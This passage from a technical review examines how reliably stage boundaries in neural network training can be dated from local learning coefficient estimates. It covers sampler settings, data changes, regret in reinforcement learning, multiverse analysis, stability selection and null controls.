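The team repeated the experiment on three smaller transformers with different widths and numbers of heads, and listed no separate sampler settings for them. In all four architectures, the turn came later as M grew, though by different amounts. The LLC curves were mostly similar, with some visible differences. The dates come from the loss, so sampler errors can't explain why they differ between architectures. However, each combination was run with only one seed, so differences between seeds could be part of the reason.

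#### When new data add or remove a stage

In the list-sorting networks, a small change in the data can matter more than any setting. In the baseline data, neighbouring numbers in a sorted list are about 4.7 apart on average. When Urdshals and Urdshals filtered the lists to reduce the average gap to 2.2, the network went through an additional stage at the end, in which one head suppressed the other's copying. This stage still appeared at an average gap of 2.4 but not at 2.7.

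They retuned the sampler for the 2.2 data, lowering γ from 56 to 32 and raising ε from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Both changes tend to raise the LLC estimate, but the estimate at the end of training was considerably lower than in the baseline. The retuning therefore makes the lower value more credible.

Another test used training lists with some neighbouring numbers shuffled. The LLC never fell, so the baseline's main boundary, the peak before the LLC falls, had no counterpart. The heads still took on different roles, and the ranks of their weight matrices dropped.

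#### When new data change only the estimate

Lakkapragada varied the difficulty of several problems while keeping the sampler settings the same within each, but estimated the LLC only at the end of training. These tests show how a change of data affects the estimate when the true LLC is known. The grokking experiment used a single modulus, 53, so it can't show whether boundary times hold on harder versions of the task.

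One test used networks that multiply two matrices to produce a 100 by 100 matrix of rank r, for which the exact LLC is r(200 − r)/2. The curve fitted to the estimated LLCs at 20 ranks from 1 to 100 was about −0.429r² + 87.3r. Ignoring any constant term, this is 11% to 13% too low at every rank. An error this uniform would not shift the peaks and troughs.

The other test went badly, and for a reason that matters to anyone moving settings between datasets. The models were polynomials of degree d, whose d + 1 coefficients each affect the output in a different way, so the LLC should be (d + 1)/2. The estimates were lower, and they fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Lakkapragada attributes this to different polynomials giving the same outputs on a narrow interval. But two polynomials that agree everywhere on an interval must have the same coefficients. (With only 500 data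 points, coefficients beyond about the 500th really are undetermined, but this doesn't explain the effect at lower degrees.)

Localization is a more likely reason why changing the data lowered the estimate but not the true LLC. Halving the width of the input interval around zero divides the curvature along the coefficient of x⁵ by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That direction still counts in full towards the true LLC, but its curvature can drop so far below the threshold that it adds almost nothing to the estimate. If the training data changed scale partway through a run, the same effect could create a boundary where the network's complexity had not changed.

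### A different objective

Reinforcement learning trains a network through rewards instead of correct answers. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the theory of the LLC to this case in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replace the loss with the regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the network's policy earns.

Replacing the loss with regret changes what the sampler's settings mean. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy and the true LLC unchanged, but multiplies the regret and all its curvatures by ten. A direction exactly at the curvature threshold would then count almost in full, while dividing the rewards by ten would almost remove it from the estimate. A value of γ/nβ chosen for a loss in nats therefore can't be applied directly to regret.

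The same issue arises between different loss functions in ordinary training. Carroll and colleagues use squared error on data with a noise variance of 0.125. The corresponding log-likelihood loss is the squared error divided by twice the variance, so it is four times as large. With the same γ and nβ, using squared error therefore makes the threshold four times as high on the log-likelihood scale.

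Elliott and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese is often in the top-left corner and otherwise in a random cell. The network passes through several phases:

- It moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- It moves up or left in a fixed pattern. In one version of this phase it ignores the cheese, and in another it passes through the cheese when it can.
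- It goes straight to the cheese.

The grid has only 14,520 states, so the researchers can compute the regret exactly. They assign a phase automatically when the policy is close enough to one of these descriptions, with a cutoff of 15% of the largest possible distance. The phase boundaries therefore don't depend on the sampler. They do depend on the cutoff, and a stricter one would make each phase start later and end earlier.

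The researchers varied how quickly rewards lose value over time and how often the cheese appears outside the corner. Both affect how much the network gains by leaving a phase. If the cheese is more often in a random cell, a policy that always heads for the corner misses more reward, and by the formula for n above the network should abandon it sooner. A boundary that moved for this reason would reflect a real difference in development, and a detector that kept it at the same step would be wrong.

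Regret dropped and the LLC estimate rose at the transitions between phases, and later phases had higher estimates. In the first phase the estimate averaged 28.4, with a spread of 5.7 across 25 seeds. This 20% spread is a problem for any detector that recognizes a phase by a fixed LLC value, because that value would have to be far enough from the neighbouring phases' values in every run.

In the last phase, the LLC fell gradually in every run while the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a change in how the network represents the same policy. The plateau rule would put a boundary at the peak where the fall begins, but that boundary would not be visible in the policy. Random noise is unlikely to explain a fall that occurred in every run, but the LLC, which is also used to date the other boundaries, can't be used to distinguish a real simplification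 from a bias that grows during training.

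## How can a boundary's stability be tested when its true time is unknown?

A boundary in a large network usually has no independent date, so researchers can't measure its timing error directly. But they can measure how far the boundary moves when the detector's settings change, and how often the detector reports boundaries where nothing happened. The procedure below is a proposal that no published study seems to have carried out in full.

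1. Tune the settings on one testbed, then freeze them. This gives a starting point that the researcher didn't choose by looking at the target's curve.
2. Run the frozen detector on a second testbed with known times of change and record the timing error. The error on the first testbed is too optimistic, because the researcher chose the settings that made it small.
3. Before running the target model, write down the claim that the boundary is meant to support and a range for each setting. Otherwise it is easy to narrow the ranges until the boundary stops moving.
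4. Run the detector on the target with every combination of settings. Report the earliest and latest boundary times, and the share of combinations that found the boundary at all.
5. Run the same combinations on training runs or periods with no known transition, and count the boundaries.
6. Repeat over several training seeds and several sampler seeds. A new training seed changes the network, while a new sampler seed changes only the measurement.
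7. Compare the result with a statistic that works differently, because every combination of settings could share the same error.

The second testbed should change about as gradually as the target, since abrupt changes hide the effect of γ. The regression transformers of Carroll and colleagues would suit this step, because their loss on new tasks shows when they change, without a sampler. The time of that change shifts with the number of tasks, and a useful detector's boundary should shift with it.

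### One boundary under nine settings

The numbers in this table are invented. They show when a detector places one boundary in a model like the two-layer language model, with nβ fixed at 21.7:

| | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 50 | 5,900 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| γ = 100 | 6,400 | 6,500 | 6,600 |
| γ = 200 | 6,900 | 7,000 | 7,200 |

The range for γ puts the curvature threshold between 2.3 and 9.2 to cover the different interpretations of the published γ for the real model.

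The researcher would report the boundary as "between steps 5,900 and 7,200" rather than "step 6,500". Whether that counts as stable depends on the claim. Suppose the claim is that the boundary came before the induction heads formed, which happened at step 8,500 according to an attention score. All nine times are earlier than that. Even if the timing error on the second testbed was 10%, the latest time would move only from 7,200 to 7,920, so the boundary is stable for this claim.

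Suppose the team changed the training data at step 6,700 and wants to know whether the boundary came first. It did in six cells but not in the other three, so the boundary is unstable for this claim. The nine cells are not a random sample, so these counts don't give a two-thirds probability that the boundary came first. All three cells with the later boundary have γ = 200, so the answer depends on which γ is right.

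The interval also doesn't show how much the boundary shifts with each setting. In the table, doubling ε moves the boundary by about 100 steps, but doubling γ moves it by about 500. If the trend continued, γ = 400 would give a time of around 7,500, so the width of the interval depends partly on the range the researcher chose. It is better to report the shift per doubling of γ as well, and to extend the range until the loss traces show chains escaping at one end or the estimate stops responding to the loss at the other.

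If the detector found no boundary with some combinations of settings, the researcher should report how many. An interval of 6,400 to 6,600 is much weaker evidence of stability if the detector found the boundary with only three of the nine combinations.

### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists call this kind of table a multiverse analysis. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed repeating an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. Their example was a published study of 275 women, which reported that the link between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). That result depended on five processing choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. Steegen et al. listed 180 combinations of alternatives, removed 60 that were inconsistent,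 and reran the analysis on the other 120. Only 7 gave a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce.

A second study gave a mixed result, with 88 of 210 combinations significant. Steegen et al. arranged all the p-values in a grid, and much of the variation came from how the analysis classified women who were dating one partner. They suggest addressing the cause of such variation with a clearer question or a better theory. For a stage detector, that would mean finding a theoretical reason to prefer one curvature threshold.

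Fixing the choices in advance doesn't replace this analysis. Steegen et al. point out that a preregistered study still reports only one combination of choices, so readers can't tell whether the result holds under the others. Similarly, freezing the detector's settings on a testbed keeps the researcher from picking a convenient boundary, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable setting would have moved it.

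The method is limited because someone has to decide which options are reasonable, and because it shows how the results vary without giving a single number and a threshold for passing. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a multidisciplinary guide to the method, note that researchers can often defend their choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

Varying a stage detector's smoothing and boundary rules takes almost no extra compute, because the sampler doesn't have to be rerun. Nine sampler curves, each processed with three smoothing strengths and three tolerances, give 81 boundary times. The researcher should drop combinations in which the sampler clearly failed, as Steegen et al. dropped inconsistent ones, but should report how many were dropped and why.

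### Stability selection

A multiverse table shows where a boundary moves as the settings change, but it doesn't limit the number of false boundaries. Stability selection comes closer to doing that. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) presents the method as a way to choose relevant variables from a large set. It repeatedly draws a random half of the data, runs a selection procedure on it, and records which variables are picked. It then keeps the variables picked in more than a chosen share π of the draws.

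One test of stability selection used 115 samples with measurements of 4,088 genes, with the values of all but 6 genes shuffled so that the shuffled genes could only be noise. A standard method, with its penalty tuned by cross-validation, selected 14 shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all unshuffled, and a version with extra randomness ranked all six unshuffled genes ahead of any shuffled one.

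Under two assumptions, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ( (2π − 1)·p )

where p is the number of variables and q is the average number picked from each half, counting a variable if any of the penalties under consideration selects it. To apply this to a training run, a researcher could divide the run into windows and treat each window as a variable that either contains a boundary or doesn't. With 50 windows, an average of 4 picked and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.4 false boundaries. With π = 0.6 it is 1.6. If a wider range of penalties raised q to 8, the bound at π = 0.9 would also be 1.6. The researcher therefore doesn't have to settle on one penalty, but pays for including loose ones.

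The theorem's assumptions don't fit training curves well. It requires the procedure to do at least as well as random guessing, which is plausible, but it also requires the noise variables to be interchangeable, and LLC estimates are noisier late in training than early. The theorem also assumes independent data. Halving the probe data comes close to this, but beyond a certain size the amount of data barely affects the estimates. Halves above that size would all give nearly the same curve, so a false boundary could appear in all of them. Using a new sampler seed for each half would at least vary the sampler's noise.

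*An Encoding Approach for Stable Change Point Detection* (Wang and Hsieh, 2021) adapts the idea to time series. The method converts the series into several sequences of zeros and ones, searches each for changes, and keeps the locations with enough votes. It assumes that observations are independent, but neighbouring checkpoints are not.

### Random error in a single boundary

Even with fixed settings, noise makes a boundary's time uncertain. *Note on a non-parametric method for change-point detection* (2025) describes a way to measure this uncertainty. The method finds the most likely change, simulates 1,000 new series by resampling the data on each side, and locates the change again in each one. The middle 95% of the new locations form the interval. The method treats the values on each side as interchangeable, so a researcher would need to remove the slopes from an LLC curve before using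 it. The interval also leaves out the effect of the settings, so it can be narrow even when the interval from the grid is wide.

Testing whether the change is real is harder. A t-test comparing the segments on either side of the detected boundary, the obvious approach described in *TUNE* (2024), finds false changes too often because the detector has already picked the place where the segments differ most. In a flat curve of 100 independent estimates, the best split would pass an ordinary 5% test more than half the time. Selective p-values correct for this by accounting for the fact that the same data were used to choose which split to test. *Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms* (2018) develops such tests for several common detectors and notes that little earlier work had addressed the problem. A simpler remedy is to locate the boundary with one sampler seed and test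 it with another, though this would miss an error common to both seeds.

### Controls with nothing to find

The control that needs the least compute uses a single checkpoint. The researcher estimates its LLC 500 times with different sampler seeds and gives the results to the detector as if they were a training run. The network never changes, so any boundary the detector reports is false. This control captures the sampler's noise but not a bias that drifts as the network changes.

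Shuffling the order of a real run's estimates is also an easy control to run, but it would make the detector look better than it is because it breaks up the slow drifts that neighbouring checkpoints share.

Training runs without the expected transition make a more realistic control. For a detector meant to date grokking, the 332 modular-addition networks that never grokked in Lakkapragada's experiment would work. For other detectors, it is hard to be sure that nothing happened, since a toy model of superposition still learned two features without the expected jump. Quiet periods have the same problem. For example, the language model's last stage split in three of five runs. Some of the boundaries found in these controls may be real, so their count is best treated as an upper estimate of the number of false boundaries.

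If a detector finds no boundaries in 10 independent control curves, its true rate of false alarms per curve could still be as high as 26%. It takes about 60 control curves with no false alarms to bring that limit below 5%.

### Repeating over seeds

Hoogland and colleagues found that the LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500 in all five of their language models. Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way, and in some runs the LLC of the whole model never fell. Some models also developed one induction head, while others developed two.

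The two teams listed different sampler settings. Wang and colleagues give nβ as 30 and γ as 200, which puts the threshold at 6.7. They also used 4 chains instead of 20, which makes the random error about 2.2 times as large if the chains are independent. The missing stage could therefore be a real difference between networks or a failure to detect a small fall. In every run, the LLC estimates for individual heads that had memorised common token sequences began to fall after the second stage, which suggests that part of the change always happened.

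A report on several seeds should therefore give the share of runs in which the boundary appears and the range of its times in those runs.

### What the test costs

The first two rows of the table use the running times that Hoogland and colleagues reported for the two-layer model. The last row assumes that computing a curve for one attention head takes 15 minutes.

| Estimate | One curve | 3 × 3 grid, one training run | 3 × 3 grid, five training runs, two sampler seeds |
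|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 20 chains | 200 GPU-hours | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Whole model, fewer chains | 2 TPU-hours | 18 | 180 |
| One attention head (assumed) | 0.25 hours | 2.25 | 22.5 |

In 200 hours on the relevant hardware, the first method can produce one curve but no grid. The second can complete the whole test in the last column, and the third can complete it for eight heads. Extra training runs add little time to the first method, because training is much faster than sampling.

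Using fewer chains reduces the compute the grid needs but may hide small stages. If the random error in each estimate is 1 with 20 chains, it is about 2.2 with 4, which is more than the fall of 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500. The reduction in compute may also be smaller than expected, since the one-layer model took about 125 GPU-hours even with 6 chains.

A researcher can save more compute by sampling only near the boundary. If the 200 GPU-hours covered 500 checkpoints, each took 24 minutes, so the 71 checkpoints from step 4,000 to step 11,000 would take about 28 GPU-hours, and a 3 × 3 grid about 250. This would show how far the boundary moves, but not how many false boundaries appear elsewhere in the run. It makes sense to run the whole grid with few chains first, find the settings that matter, and then repeat the most extreme combinations near the boundary with 20 chains.

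### When all the settings agree on a wrong answer

Nine samplers could give matching times because they share a bias, since they all start at the same checkpoint, use the same formula and respond to the same slope in the loss. Even a boundary that doesn't move as γ changes can come from a sampler that mostly tracks that slope.

The grid may also miss the ε values that matter. Wang and colleagues report that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in the two-layer model reached about 5,000 during training. In the quadratic calculation, the sampler diverges at that curvature unless ε is below about 0.00004, and every ε in the example is at least ten times that limit. Yet Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates with ε = 0.001. This may be because the steep region is so narrow that the loss stops being quadratic within a single step, or because the eigenvalue refers to a loss on a different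 scale. Either way, agreement between ε = 0.0005 and ε = 0.002 doesn't show that the sampler samples the steepest directions correctly. Repeating a few checkpoints with ε = 0.00003 and chains about 30 times as long would be a better test.

Agreement with a measure that is computed differently is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues compared the LLC with the Hessian trace, which uses second derivatives at one point, while the LLC sampler uses first derivatives at many nearby points. They argue that this difference makes the two measures less likely to share errors. The trace appeared to show the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at 6,500, and it kept rising after step 17,000, when the LLC had mostly levelled off.

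The two measures aren't fully independent, though, because a strongly localized sampler also tracks steepness. Their agreement would rule out many sampling errors but wouldn't show that the boundary marks a change in degeneracy. Choosing among many alternative measures can also mislead. Wang and colleagues disabled individual heads in three ways, and one of the three showed a peak at step 6,500 for one head. A researcher who reported only that result would seem to have independent confirmation of the boundary.

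A researcher can test the detector on the target architecture by planting a change at a known step. The researcher trains two copies of the target from the same checkpoint and adds a new kind of data to the first copy's training at a chosen step. A boundary that appears only in the first copy, and only after that step, is probably a response to the new data. If the detector places a boundary before that step in the first copy alone, the timing is wrong, because the copies were identical until then. The test can't measure exactly how late a detection is, because the network takes an unknown time to learn from the new data. The planted change may also be more abrupt than the changes that arise in ordinary training.
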